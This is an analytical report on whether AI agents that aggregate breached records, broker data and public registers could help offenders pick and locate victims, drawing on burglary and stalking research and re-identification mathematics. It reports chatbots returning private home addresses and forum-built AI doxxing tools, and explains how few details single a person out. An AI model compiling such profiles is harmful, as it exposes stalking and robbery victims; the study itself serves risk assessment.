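# AI-assisted target identification and the risk of physical violence from aggregated personal data

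## What is the worry, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Target identification is the stage of a crime in which the offender, before going near the victim, decides whom to attack or extort and establishes who and where that person is. Offenders have always had to do this in some form, by watching a street, paying an informant or following someone home. Much of the information that would save them this work is now digital, but it is scattered across separate files, with an email address in one, a purchase in another and a house deed in a third. Aggregated data is what results when someone joins such records into one profile of a person.

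The worry is that AI lets people with no special skill link scattered personal data for little money. A language model with access to a search engine can read many pages, identify accounts that probably belong to the same person, and write up what it finds. More offenders could then work out who is worth robbing and where that person lives, which could lead to more extortion and violence.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made the general argument before today's models existed. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they predicted that cheap AI labour would let more people carry out attacks, let them attack more often, and make it worthwhile to attack people who had not been worth the effort. Attackers often want victims with particular properties, such as high net worth, but researching each victim takes labour, so they have to choose between attacking many people carelessly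 and a few people carefully. Automating the research eases this trade-off. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also foresaw attackers using AI to estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay from their behaviour online. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* extends the argument to ordinary people, who may begin to get the kind of attention that cyberattackers once gave only to millionaires and billionaires.

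Both works reason mainly from crimes committed on computers. Brundage and colleagues used spear phishing, in which fraudulent messages are tailored to one recipient, as their main example, and added that similar reasoning applies to physical threats that require a lot of human labour. It is far from clear how well the argument applies to a crime that someone has to commit in person.

### Where the records lie, and what has protected people so far

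Some of the records come from data breaches, in which personal data leaks from an organisation that was supposed to keep it private. A breach need not involve hacking. In France, a tax official came under investigation on suspicion of passing people's details from government files to criminals. Other records are open by design, including public registers and public ledgers. Public registers are official records that people may inspect, such as lists of property owners or court files. Public ledgers are transaction records that anyone can read. The best known, the Bitcoin blockchain, shows amounts and account addresses but no names. Protos' *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media* explains that analysts can still link the addresses to people by comparing activity on the ledger with data from elsewhere.

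A data broker gathers and sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. People-search sites are data brokers that sell or show individuals' addresses, phone numbers and relatives to the public. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, compares such a site with the paper record behind it. Getting the paper record meant knowing roughly where the subject lived, going to a government building, completing the formalities and perhaps waiting. A people-search site provides the same address for a few dollars or less to anyone who has the subject's name and perhaps an approximate age.

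Practical obscurity, rather than legal secrecy, protected the people described in paper records. Information about them existed but was hard to find or combine. Searching took time and money, and it could expose the searcher, since a clerk might remember who asked. Practical obscurity is a matter of degree, and it was weakening long before language models arrived. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the models now remove it for people who write under pseudonyms, by reducing the time and money an investigation takes rather than by finding anything a skilled investigator would miss.

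Combining pieces of personal data matters as much as finding them. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a "mosaic effect", in which an agent (a model that can take actions such as web searches on its own) combines harmless fragments into something that no single source contains. In the paper's example, a user posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details masked and calls the work a first paper. In another post, the same user mentions good food near campus. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. Neither post gives a name, but comparing them with the public list may leave few candidates. The paper warns that such profiles can also reveal a person's routines, and it names stalking as one of the dangers.

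### Four steps from data to harm

The path from a record to an injured person has four steps:

1. The offender selects a person, or an account that seems to belong to somebody worth attacking.
2. The offender establishes that person's identity.
3. The offender finds a location: a home, a workplace, a regular route.
4. The offender carries out the attack.

AI acts mainly on the first three steps. Wealth estimation of the kind Brundage and colleagues foresaw is part of selection. Establishing identity may require record linkage (deciding whether two records describe the same person) or deanonymisation (finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or record). Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested AI agents on this step in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. They gave the agents location traces simulated around the true home and work addresses of real people, and let them search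 public sources without human help. The agents correctly named the person in 18 of 43 cases. The time per case was measured in minutes and the cost in dollars.

Sherman reports a small test by the technology site Futurism that bears on the location step. Futurism's writers gave one chatbot the names of 33 people who were not public figures. The chatbot returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 and current work addresses for four more. Sherman put a general request for someone's home address to four other chatbots, and all four refused at first.

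The steps do not always come in this order. In the experiment by Thees and colleagues, the location came first and the name second, as they would for anyone starting with movement data from a broker. Some offenders can also skip steps.

The fourth step, the attack, differs from the earlier ones because physical violence requires people willing to commit it, a way to reach the victim and a readiness to risk prison, none of which a language model supplies. Remote extortion is the exception because the attack is itself a message. CivAI expects AI to help with that too, by picking out the most sensitive data and tailoring the threat to the victim's psychology. A forecast about extortion by message therefore does not necessarily hold for kidnapping or assault.

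### Three kinds of offender

How much any of this matters depends on what the offender does not yet know.

Offenders who want money can choose among many victims, so they first have to find out who has money they could take. Cryptocurrency gives the clearest examples, because a holder under duress can transfer a fortune on the spot. CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company, uses the term "wrench attack" for incidents in which someone uses violence, intimidation or credible threats to make a victim hand over digital assets or the means of reaching them. The company's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* describes attackers as weighing the likely payout against the risk. It counts rich people who disclose their holdings on social media among the soft targets, since they typically have no professional security. These offenders need data that reveals wealth before a name and an address become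 useful to them.

Stalkers and abusive partners usually start with a particular person in mind. According to CDC's *About Stalking*, the most common perpetrators are intimate partners and acquaintances, for both female and male victims. A Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, enclosed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women’s Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022), estimated that 3.4 million US residents aged 16 or over were victims of stalking in 2019. About 67% knew the stalker, 18% said the stalker was a stranger, and 14% could not say what the relationship was.

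Most of these offenders have already chosen their victim and know who the victim is, so they may lack only the victim's location. They often try to get it from other people. About 42% of victims of what the Bureau calls traditional stalking (following, waiting or turning up, as opposed to calls and online contact) said the stalker had harassed their friends or relatives for information about their whereabouts. That figure does not separate stalkers who had lost track of a victim's home from those who wanted to know where the victim was on a given evening. But for someone who has moved to get away, the main protection may be that the offender does not know the new address, and a single correct lookup removes it. Sherman writes that abusive people have used data brokers in this way for decades.

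Attackers with a political or personal grievance choose a symbol or an official whose name is already public, but they lack an address, increasingly a home address. *Threats to 'high-profile' officials at their homes are on the rise* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) describes a confidential memo from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department's analysts counted ten known attacks or disrupted plots against high-profile officials since 2018, seven of them in the two years before the memo. They thought tighter security at offices and government buildings was probably pushing attackers towards private homes. They also noted that attackers can scout remotely using mapping software and personal information found online, which gives police fewer chances to notice them. Ten cases are too few to establish a trend, but the reasoning about scouting does not depend on the number of cases.

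The distinction between these attackers and robbers is not absolute. The U.S. Secret Service reports from its research on assassins, and on people who came close to an attack, that they consider several targets before acting. An attacker who has trouble finding one official may therefore choose another.

### How often a search would be right

A search that produces names is useful to an offender only if enough of the names are right. Precision is the share of a method's reported matches that are correct. Recall is the share of true matches that the method finds. The base rate is how common the sought trait is in the population searched, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

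Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone uses a method to look for people with large cryptocurrency holdings. It finds 80% of the real holders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. They run it once on the general population, where one person in a thousand is such a holder, and once on a leaked customer list from a cryptocurrency firm, where one in ten is.

| | General population | Leaked customer list |
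|---|---|---|
| People searched | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real holders (base rate) | 100 (0.1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Holders found (recall 80%) | 80 | 8,000 |
| Others flagged by mistake (1%) | 999 | 900 |
| Precision | 7% | 90% |

The method is the same in both columns, but only about one in fourteen of the people it flags in the general population is the right person, compared with nine in ten on the leaked list. A good list can therefore help an offender more than a better model. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that when matching accounts, a guess will probably be wrong if the person is very unlikely to have a match in the pool.

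Recall depends on which cases one counts as re-identifiable. Thees and colleagues judged that only 25 of their 43 cases could be re-identified. The 18 correct names therefore give a recall of 72% among those 25 cases and 42% among all 43.

These errors matter much less to a stalker, who knows the target's name and can recognise their face. Low precision does not make anyone safe either. A wrong match may only waste a robber's time, but it may also send him to the house of someone who has no cryptocurrency to give up.

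### Capability, use and effect

People often confuse three questions: whether AI can identify targets from aggregated personal data, whether offenders use it to do so, and whether violence rises as a result. Even if the answer to one is yes, the answer to the next may be no.

Experiments can answer the question of capability, and the tests by Thees and colleagues and by Futurism provide evidence on it. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models and privacy, also addresses capability, arguing that search agents let people without technical skills dig up sensitive details about others. The paper says this enables stalking, but the evidence it cites, like the tests, involves no offender. That evidence is anecdotal and concerns exposure, such as a search that turns up the name of someone's pet, a common answer to security questions.

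There is now some direct evidence that people who mean harm use AI to compile personal data on their targets. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* describes a fringe internet forum whose users have built several AI tools since October 2025 for doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to expose them to harassment. The tools draw on breached records, and the builder of one called it fully autonomous. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, a Russian news report on the same research, adds that the researchers found finished files on at least four private individuals. Forum users warned one another that the models mix up different people or invent details, and Antipov points out that a false file can direct a campaign of abuse at someone uninvolved. The harm on record is harassment, and neither account links any of the tools to a physical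 attack.

AI's effect on attacks is the hardest thing to judge, because it depends on what would have happened without AI. Counts of attacks are not enough on their own. CertiK counts only verified, public events, so its figures leave out victims who kept quiet, and they can rise because more victims come forward or more people own cryptocurrency. The rise in attacks on officials' homes that Homeland Security described came before the AI agents in these experiments existed, and its analysts attributed it to polarisation, conspiracy theories, better-guarded offices and ordinary online data. Even if an attacker is proven to have used AI, it might have made no difference. If he asked a chatbot for an address that a people-search site would have sold him for two dollars, the attack would probably have gone ahead without AI.

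## How do offenders choose their victims?

How much offenders gain from easily obtained information about people depends on how they find victims without it. Most of the research on this comes from decades of interviews with burglars, in prisons and on the street. Researchers have questioned robbers and kidnappers about it far less often. Burglary is an imperfect guide to violence because a burglar usually hopes to find nobody at home, whereas a robber who wants the password to an account needs the owner there. Burglars are still useful to study because, like robbers, they have to work out from the outside who owns something worth taking.

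### Theories of target choice

*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) brings together three theories that treat opportunity as a cause of crime. Marcus Felson originated one of them, routine activity theory, with Lawrence Cohen, and Ronald Clarke developed another, the rational choice perspective, with Derek Cornish.

According to the rational choice perspective, offenders commit crimes to get something they want, and they weigh benefits, risks and effort, if only for a moment. They have poor information and consider only a few of these factors at once. The chance that somebody will stop them on the spot matters more to them than a prison sentence later. Felson and Clarke also sort crimes by the offender's purpose rather than by legal category. A joyrider picks a car that is fun to drive, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and someone who only wants to get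 home takes whichever car is easiest to steal. These thieves need different information, although the law treats them alike. Robbery likewise covers both a mugging at a bus stop and a planned raid on one particular family.

According to routine activity theory, crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the crime, more often a neighbour or a doorman than a police officer. A target's suitability depends on its value to the offender, its inertia (how hard it is to move), its visibility and how easy it is to reach. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it does not. Felson and Clarke apply this to the rise in burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, when household electronics became lighter and more homes stood empty during the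 day. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale.

This theory gives the clearest reason to worry about aggregated data. Someone with a fortune in a digital account may live in an ordinary house and drive an ordinary car, so nobody in the street can tell they are wealthy. A profile compiled from several records can reveal that wealth to a stranger in another city, and the address tells him where the person lives. Neighbours may still notice him, though the profile may suggest when they and the victim are likely to be out.

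Crime pattern theory holds that offenders tend to find their targets within their "awareness space", the places where they spend time, such as home, work and a favourite bar, and the routes between them. They choose from the places and people they have already come across rather than searching a whole city for the best victim. Some crimes cluster at the edges between neighbourhoods, where people do not know one another and an outsider can offend and then retreat to his own area.

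A crime script is a step-by-step account of how offenders prepare, commit and follow up a type of crime. Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where the standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. In professional car theft, thieves steal the car, hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over. Cornish wanted prevention to address every step, because designers of safeguards had tended to concentrate on a few, such as target selection. A database lookup helps only with choosing and locating a victim, and the offender still has to travel there, get in, control the people inside and escape.

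Not everyone accepts that offenders choose their victims by rational calculation. In *Burglars on the Job*, a review of a book by Richard Wright and Scott Decker, Moran calls the evidence for rational choice theory mixed at best and argues that the theory leaves little room for emotion. The dispute matters for AI-assisted targeting because a calculating offender would use better information if he could get it easily, while a desperate one might not bother.

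### How much burglars plan

Wright and Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis around 1990. According to Moran, they recruited the burglars through a former thief with a good reputation on the street and then through a chain of contacts, and three quarters of the burglars had no burglary conviction. The study is unusually valuable because it doesn't rely on prisoners, who have all been caught and may shape their answers with parole in mind.

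For *Choosing the Target*, Wright and Decker (1996) took 70 of these burglars back to the scenes of recent crimes and asked why they had chosen those buildings over similar ones nearby. All but a few already had a possible target in mind when they needed money. They had usually noticed it during their daily activities and kept a casual eye on it since, so they knew something about the occupants' routine. Some knew the occupants personally or had a tip from someone with inside knowledge.

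Hearnden and Magill (2004), in *Decision-making by house burglars*, interviewed 82 male burglars in southern England, most of them in custody. Of the 73 who answered a question about planning their latest burglary, most said they had decided to burgle well in advance but chose the house and method later. Only 14 said they had planned it completely, and 20 called it a spur-of-the-moment decision. Hearnden and Magill warn that experienced burglars may make their decisions sound more orderly in hindsight than they were.

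The largest of these surveys found less planning. Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012), in *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, collected questionnaires from 422 prisoners in three US states. About 12% said they typically planned their burglaries, 41% said they mostly acted on the spur of the moment, and 37% said it varied. When they did plan, nearly half carried out the burglary within a day. These figures need some caution because only 28% of the prisoners invited took part, and because the conclusion puts the share of spur-of-the-moment burglars at about two thirds, while the results put it at 41%.

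On the other side, *Expertise, emotion and specialization* (2020) states that burglaries rarely happen on the spur of the moment and usually follow a long chain of decisions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating the decision to burgle and the choice of house as one decision. The burglars in St. Louis often had a house in mind before they had a pressing reason to burgle it, while those in England often decided to burgle before they had a house. Either group could truthfully describe the same crime as planned or as sudden, depending on which decision they meant. Cornish makes the related point that an offender who seems impulsive may be acting on an opportunity he noticed casually some time before.

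In either case, burglars gather their information on the way to somewhere else. This takes little effort, so an easier way of searching would not save them much.

### Tips, insiders and people they know

Burglars rely on other people for much of what they do not see themselves. In the survey by Blevins and colleagues, slightly under a third of the prisoners had spent time watching a place beforehand. Just under a fifth had received information from an insider or informant, and about a fifth from a friend. Earlier studies they review found men using what they had learned in lawful jobs such as landscaping and construction. The French tax official suspected of selling people's details to criminals would be a modern example of someone exploiting information from a lawful job, in this case from a government database.

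Many burglars need no tip because they know the victim. Of the 72 men Hearnden and Magill asked, 38 had burgled the home of someone they knew, whom they most often described as a friend, an associate in crime or a neighbour. Nearly two thirds of all 72 had gone back to a property and stolen from it again. Their most common reason was that they knew there was something worth taking, because they had left it behind or had since seen new goods arrive.

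The burglars were much warier of second-hand information. Only 18 of 80 had ever targeted a house that they knew or believed somebody else had burgled. The others usually had not because they did not trust the source. A bought or machine-made profile of a household may well be correct, but a burglar has no easy way to tell, and he takes the risk if it is wrong. The forum users who warned one another that AI tools confuse different people had the same problem. An insider has a reputation to lose and can answer questions, so his tip may be worth more than a longer document from an unknown source.

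### Cues of reward, risk and effort

Burglars standing in front of a house assess it quickly. In a 1980s study by Bennett and Wright, burglars looked at photographs and videos of homes and said, unprompted, which details attracted them, including open windows, hidden access at the rear and signs of good maintenance. According to *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019), which summarises this and later work, the cues that matter most to experienced burglars are signs of wealth such as décor and cars, distance from other buildings, access from the side or back, and signs that nobody is in.

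Nee and colleagues then tested whether burglars differ from other people in this. They had 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people with no criminal history carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars examined the neighbourhood more thoroughly, spent more time but moved around less in the parts of the house that held the valuables, and took different goods from the other two groups. A virtual burglary carries no danger, so the experiment reveals little about nerve. The results support the idea that burglars acquire skill through practice, and much of that skill consists of noticing things on the spot. *Expert decision making in burglars* also supports this idea, since 45 of the 50 experienced burglars interviewed for it searched houses in a predictable pattern.

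Burglars mostly infer the likely reward. Hearnden and Magill found that the factor burglars mentioned most often was the belief that a house held goods worth taking, which they usually based on impressions of the occupants. A property record or a leaked customer list could replace some of this guesswork. It would be less useful for judging risk, because most signs of risk change from hour to hour. In Hearnden and Magill's study, 84% of burglars rated the belief that someone was at home as a deterrent, and the same share rated a visible alarm as one. About 60% of the prisoners surveyed by Blevins and colleagues said that an alarm would make them look for another target.

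These answers also show how burglary differs from personal violence. Blevins and colleagues cite earlier research in which offenders feared injury or a confrontation with the occupants more than legal punishment. Someone who steals only from empty houses may know which of his neighbours is rich but lack the nerve to break in and threaten that person, and another record about the neighbour would not give him the nerve.

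### Why offenders stay close to what they know

Interviews depend on what offenders remember and admit. Studies of crime location avoid this by starting from where the offences happened. For each offence, researchers list all the areas or streets that the offender could have chosen, then estimate which of their features made the actual choice more likely. In the simplest version of this discrete-choice model, the probability that offender *i* chooses place *j* is

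$P_{ij} = e^{V_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{V_{ik}}$

where the sum runs over every available place *k*, and $V_{ij}$ is a score that adds up the features of the place for that offender, each multiplied by a weight estimated from the data. Suppose, with an invented figure, that every kilometre from the offender's home lowers the score by 0.5. A place two kilometres away would then be $e^{2}$, or about seven times, as likely a choice as an otherwise identical place six kilometres away.

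The further a place is from an offender's home, the less likely he is to offend there. NSCR's *Crime location choice*, a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, calls this distance decay. This pattern alone does not prove that offenders prefer places they know, since a nearby target also saves time and petrol. But Bernasco's *Crime Location Choice*, an overview of this research, reports that offenders are also more likely to offend near places where they used to live. A former home may be no easier to reach than many other places, so familiarity is the better explanation.

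Later studies examine smaller areas and more kinds of familiar place. *Role of the Street Network in Burglars' Spatial Decision-Making* models 459 residential burglaries street by street and finds that the offender's familiarity with a street and the effort of reaching it both predicted which street was chosen. Burglary was more common on streets with more foot traffic from outside the area and less common on streets with more local foot traffic, as one would expect if residents act as guardians. Preferences also varied between burglars. *Relationships Between Offenders' Crime Locations and Different Prior Activity Locations* (Curtis-Ham, Bernasco and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to more types of crime, using police records of places such as the homes of offenders and their relatives.

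Studies that measure how far offenders travel from home can include only crimes for which police have identified the offender. Offenders who travel far to attack strangers may be harder to catch, so these studies probably overstate how local crime is. Hearnden and Magill used interviews that did not depend on police records of individual crimes, and still found that half of the 70 burglars they asked had never gone more than about 30 miles to burgle a house.

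Online data could in principle widen an offender's awareness space to people and streets he has never seen. But a local knows more about a rich person's home than its address. In *Familiar Locations and Similar Activities*, Curtis-Ham, Bernasco and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reliability of an offender's knowledge of a place from its relevance to the crime. A home address from a data broker is highly relevant to an attack at home, but it may be out of date, and a visitor cannot learn from it whether a stranger's parked car would attract attention. Mapping software can supply some of the missing knowledge, and an offender can gain more by visiting or by recruiting someone who lives nearby.

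### Do ordinary offenders search online?

The evidence that burglars look for victims online is poor. The figure that newspapers and security firms quote most often comes from a survey of 50 former burglars that Friedland, a British maker of home security products, published in 2011. Nearly four in five said that burglars were using social media to choose targets. The sample was small, and the sponsor had an interest in selling alarms. The respondents were also giving an opinion about what current thieves did, not describing their own crimes.

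Better studies offer little evidence that burglars search for new victims online. For *Burglars as Optimal Foragers*, Addis, Evans and Malleson interviewed 23 imprisoned burglars about their current methods and interpreted the answers using a theory from biology, in which foragers try to gain as much as possible for little time and danger. They found that burglars used "serial targets" to save time, which fits returning to familiar houses better than searching for new victims online. Blevins and colleagues ran their survey when social media was already common, but the sources of information they report are visits, insiders and friends.

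None of this proves that burglars do not search. The main interview studies took place between about 1989 and 2012, before most of today's data existed and long before language models. Some burglars did use the records they had. Blevins and colleagues describe earlier research in which offenders looked up a household's telephone number and rang to check whether anyone was in. They had already chosen the house, and used the lookup to deal with a risk they had noticed. A burglar who searches online today may well be doing the same thing, in which case the search helps him commit the crime but is not the reason he picked the victim.

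### Robbers and kidnappers

Robbers must face their victims, which affects whom they choose. Wright and Decker interviewed 86 active armed robbers in St. Louis for *Armed Robbers in Action* (1997). Most of the street robbery specialists said they usually robbed people involved in crime themselves, especially drug dealers and their customers. Such victims carry cash and are unlikely to go to the police, and a robber from the same neighbourhood generally knows who they are.

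A drug dealer who is robbed may come after the robber. Bruce Jacobs interviewed robbers of drug dealers for *Robbing Drug Dealers* (2000) and describes how they tried to avoid retaliation, for instance by choosing dealers who did not know them or seemed too weak to hit back. They had plenty of potential victims, so they were limited by how much danger they would accept. Better data could still help such a robber if it let him target a law-abiding stranger with as much money instead of a dealer who might shoot him, though the stranger would probably call the police.

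A street robber who robs whoever is at hand needs even less information. Felson and Clarke observe that he may attack a weaker victim in daylight if no one else is near, but might wait for darkness to attack a stronger one. He can see the victim's size, whether anyone else is near, how dark it is, and any phone or handbag on display, so he has little reason to look the victim up, which would take longer than the robbery.

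Kidnapping for ransom requires more information and more people. The kidnappers must find someone whose family or employer can pay, learn enough about the victim's movements to seize them, and know whom to contact with the demand. They must then guard the hostage, negotiate, collect the money and escape, a process that can take days and fail at any step. There is less research on how kidnappers choose victims than on how burglars choose targets, partly because families who pay may never report the crime. Still, the steps involved suggest that a profile with relatives' names and phone numbers would be more useful to a kidnapper than to a burglar, mainly for groups that already have people to guard the hostage and a place to do it.

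The distinction narrows when the crime is short. A gang that can force a transfer within an hour does not need to hold anyone for a week, which saves much of the labour, but it still needs to know who has the money. Cryptocurrency holders may therefore differ from both ordinary robbery victims and traditional hostages.

### When the victim is already known

Much violence involves no search for a victim. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that strangers committed between 21% and 27% of homicides each year from 1993 to 2008, among cases where police had recorded the relationship between killer and victim. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because police often fail to establish a relationship and killings by strangers are harder to solve. Even so, most killers already know their victim, and many know where the victim lives.

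The Bureau's 2019 survey showed that most stalkers also know their victim already. Those who need to search are mainly those whose victim has moved away. Strangers commit a larger share of robberies than of most other violent crimes. But as with the burglars who stole from friends, a robber who doesn't know the victim may still have had a tip from someone who does.

Attackers of public figures often start with a well-known name. For the U.S. Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent figures in the United States between 1949 and 1996. These people fitted no single profile, and few had directly threatened their target beforehand. Their motives affected how they chose a target. Someone who wanted fame could switch from one famous target to another, while someone with a grievance against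 a particular office had fewer alternatives.

These attackers need an opportunity to get close to their victim. For most of the period that Fein and Vossekuil covered, they could find one in a newspaper announcement of a speech or a visit. An attack at the victim's home, which Homeland Security's analysts thought was becoming more common, requires an address rather than a public event. Senior officials may have guards at home, but judges, local councillors and election workers often don't, so a hard-to-find address may be a large part of what keeps a determined attacker away from them.

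### When information is what the offender lacks

A search is more useful to an offender when acceptable victims are rare. If a share *p* of the people he might consider are acceptable, and he checks them one at a time at random, he will check 1/*p* people on average to find one. To use invented figures, suppose half of all houses would suit a burglar, while a robber wants someone with a large digital fortune, which one person in a thousand has. The burglar will check two houses on average, and the robber a thousand people. A list on which one person in ten has such a fortune cuts the robber's average to ten, but it doesn't help the burglar, who needs to check only two houses without it.

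Most burglars would settle for a different house if the first didn't suit them. Hearnden and Magill's interviewees gave money for drugs as the main reason for their recent burglaries, and 34 of the 57 who were asked had at some point spent more than £100 a day on drugs. A burglar who needs that much tonight can get it from many homes. He has little use for the name of the richest person in the county, who may live behind a gate an hour's drive away. The same is true of most street robbers. Fear of a confrontation, people nearby and the chance of being stopped deter them more than not knowing whom to target.

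Lack of information is a much greater obstacle for robbers and extortionists who seek rare and hidden wealth, for stalkers whose victims have moved, and for people with a grievance against an official whose home they cannot find. Ransom kidnappers also have trouble finding wealthy targets, but even with a good list they need accomplices to hold a hostage.

An offender can also lack more than one of the things a crime requires. A man who lacks both information and nerve will not become a robber just because someone gives him an address. The same address may be all an armed group needs if it has already agreed to rob a rich stranger but hasn't chosen one.

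## Where does the data come from, and how are separate records joined?

Few files contain everything a robber would need to find a rich stranger. Most contain one or two pieces of that information, along with details such as an email address or a birth date that also appear in other files. People join files by matching these shared details.

### What each source contributes

Breaches expose different data depending on why the organisation held it. The privacy activist aeris keeps a running list of French breaches, *C'est qui qui a fuité aujourd'hui ?* ("Who leaked today?"), which had 573 entries by late September 2026. That month a state payments agency leaked names, postal addresses, bank account numbers and the sums it had paid people. A staff-benefits site leaked identity documents and the civil status of relatives, a hotel group leaked the dates of guests' stays, and a cryptocurrency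 exchange leaked names, birth dates and phone numbers. The exchange's data suggests who may own cryptocurrency, but the entry lists no postal addresses, so an offender would need another source to find anyone's home.

The breach of ANTS, the French agency that issues identity cards, passports and driving licences, shows how large a single theft can be. In April 2026, attackers took data from 11.67 million personal and business accounts, roughly one for every six people in France, according to the official figure a junior minister gave in parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Fuite des données ANTS*). The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor, said that someone had offered 12 to 18 million lines of data for sale and that the agency had confirmed the data was genuine. According to heise online's *Agency for Secure IDs Hacked*, the seller promised up to 19 million records and may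 have been exaggerating. Investigators suspect a 15-year-old. In October, Rees (2026) reported in *Fuite de données : la CNIL va contrôler l'ANTS (France Titres)* that the French data protection authority had decided to inspect the agency.

The stolen ANTS data included names and email addresses and, for some accounts, postal addresses, phone numbers and places of birth. The minister said that the attackers had taken no biometric data and no documents submitted with applications. Nothing he listed reveals wealth, so a robber could not use the file on its own to pick out a rich victim. The file is more dangerous when combined with one that does reveal wealth, because it might supply an address that the other file lacks.

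Data brokers mainly contribute contact details and relatives' names, and some sell records of people's movements. Brokers have usually compiled their profiles from other sources, so a buyer gets records that someone else has already joined, along with the mistakes made in joining them.

Public registers tie names to official facts. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex, but nothing about health or money. Hospital records that states released without names often also included birth date, postcode and sex, so matching them to the voter list could identify patients. Property registers add a rough indication of wealth because they link owners to houses with a market value.

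Social media mostly reveals wealth and routine. Olejnik's *Physical attacks on crypto holders* notes that some cryptocurrency owners show off their wealth online and at industry conferences, and it repeats the French Interior Ministry's advice to avoid posting from such events in real time.

A routine can identify a person even without a name. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated from three months of location data that knowing four points from someone's movements would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure is a model's estimate, and the minimum they could prove was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Singling out a trail of locations does not name its owner, but a trail that ends at the same house every night makes the owner much easier to identify.

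Insiders can supply almost any of this on request. The French tax employee under investigation allegedly looked up specific people in her office's systems. According to Olejnik, some had links to cryptocurrency, while others, including recent burglary victims, did not. A tax file already connects a name to an income and an address, so someone who buys a lookup from an insider may not need to join it with other records. Olejnik adds that new EU reporting rules will put more information about cryptocurrency owners into government databases, sometimes including the value of their accounts.

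### How much information singles a person out

Researchers measure how identifying a fact is in bits. As EFF, a US digital rights group, explains in a primer, a fact that is true of a share $p$ of the population provides

$I = -\log_2 p$

bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates. Knowing someone's sex rules out about half the population, so it provides about 1 bit. The United States has about 340 million people, and singling out one of them takes $\log_2 340{,}000{,}000$, or about 28.3 bits.

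A few ordinary facts can provide that much. In Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, a birthday without the year provides 8.5 bits and an age 6.4, so a full birth date provides 14.9. Cook estimates that a US postcode provides 13.8 bits on average. It would provide about 15 if the country's roughly 33,000 postcode areas all had the same population. Together, birth date, sex and postcode provide 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28.3 needed.

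The bits of information from separate facts can be added together only if the facts are independent. In EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.6 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the birthday. Similarly, a city adds little for someone who already knows the postcode.

Even with independent facts, having enough bits on average does not make everyone unique. Take an invented postcode area with 8,500 residents, half of them women, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or 29,200 days. The chance that no other woman in the area shares a particular woman's birth date is

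$(1 - 1/29{,}200)^{4{,}249} \approx 0.86.$

In an area with 40,000 residents, the same calculation gives about 50%. People are harder to single out if they live in crowded areas or were born in years with many births.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode probably identified 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not fully explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method. He suspected that the 1990 data was partly to blame, since the full census tables could not be searched by postcode and the smaller searchable sample gave ages only in five-year groups. Hayes (2014), in *American Scientist*, also gets 87% with a rough calculation that spreads people evenly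 across ages and postcodes, but points out that the real population is not spread evenly. Golle's figure is probably better because he used counts for each year of age in each postcode area.

Golle also calculated how much depends on the exact birth date. His results for 2000 give the share of Americans whom each combination makes unique, together with their sex:

| Birth information | With postcode | With county |
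|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Withholding the day and month of birth protects people far more than one might guess. The median American under 50 is in a group of about 200 people with the same sex, postcode and year of birth. With a full birth date and only a county, 43.6% of people are in a group of five or fewer, and one more fact may be enough to identify those who are not already unique.

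A unique set of personal details reveals someone's name only if somebody also has a list that contains the name alongside the same details. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later test in which Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers who had published their DNA data. Of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 had given their birth date, sex and postcode. The team named 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. Counting nicknames and variants of first names as correct, 97% of those names were right, which means the team correctly named about 40% of the 579.

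The size of the pool matters too. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, criticise the rule that about 28 bits are enough to identify anyone in the United States, because it assumes that every combination of details is equally common. They measure the share of people a method would identify correctly. If four people have identical details, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, and the overall score is the average of these chances:

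$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{s_i}$

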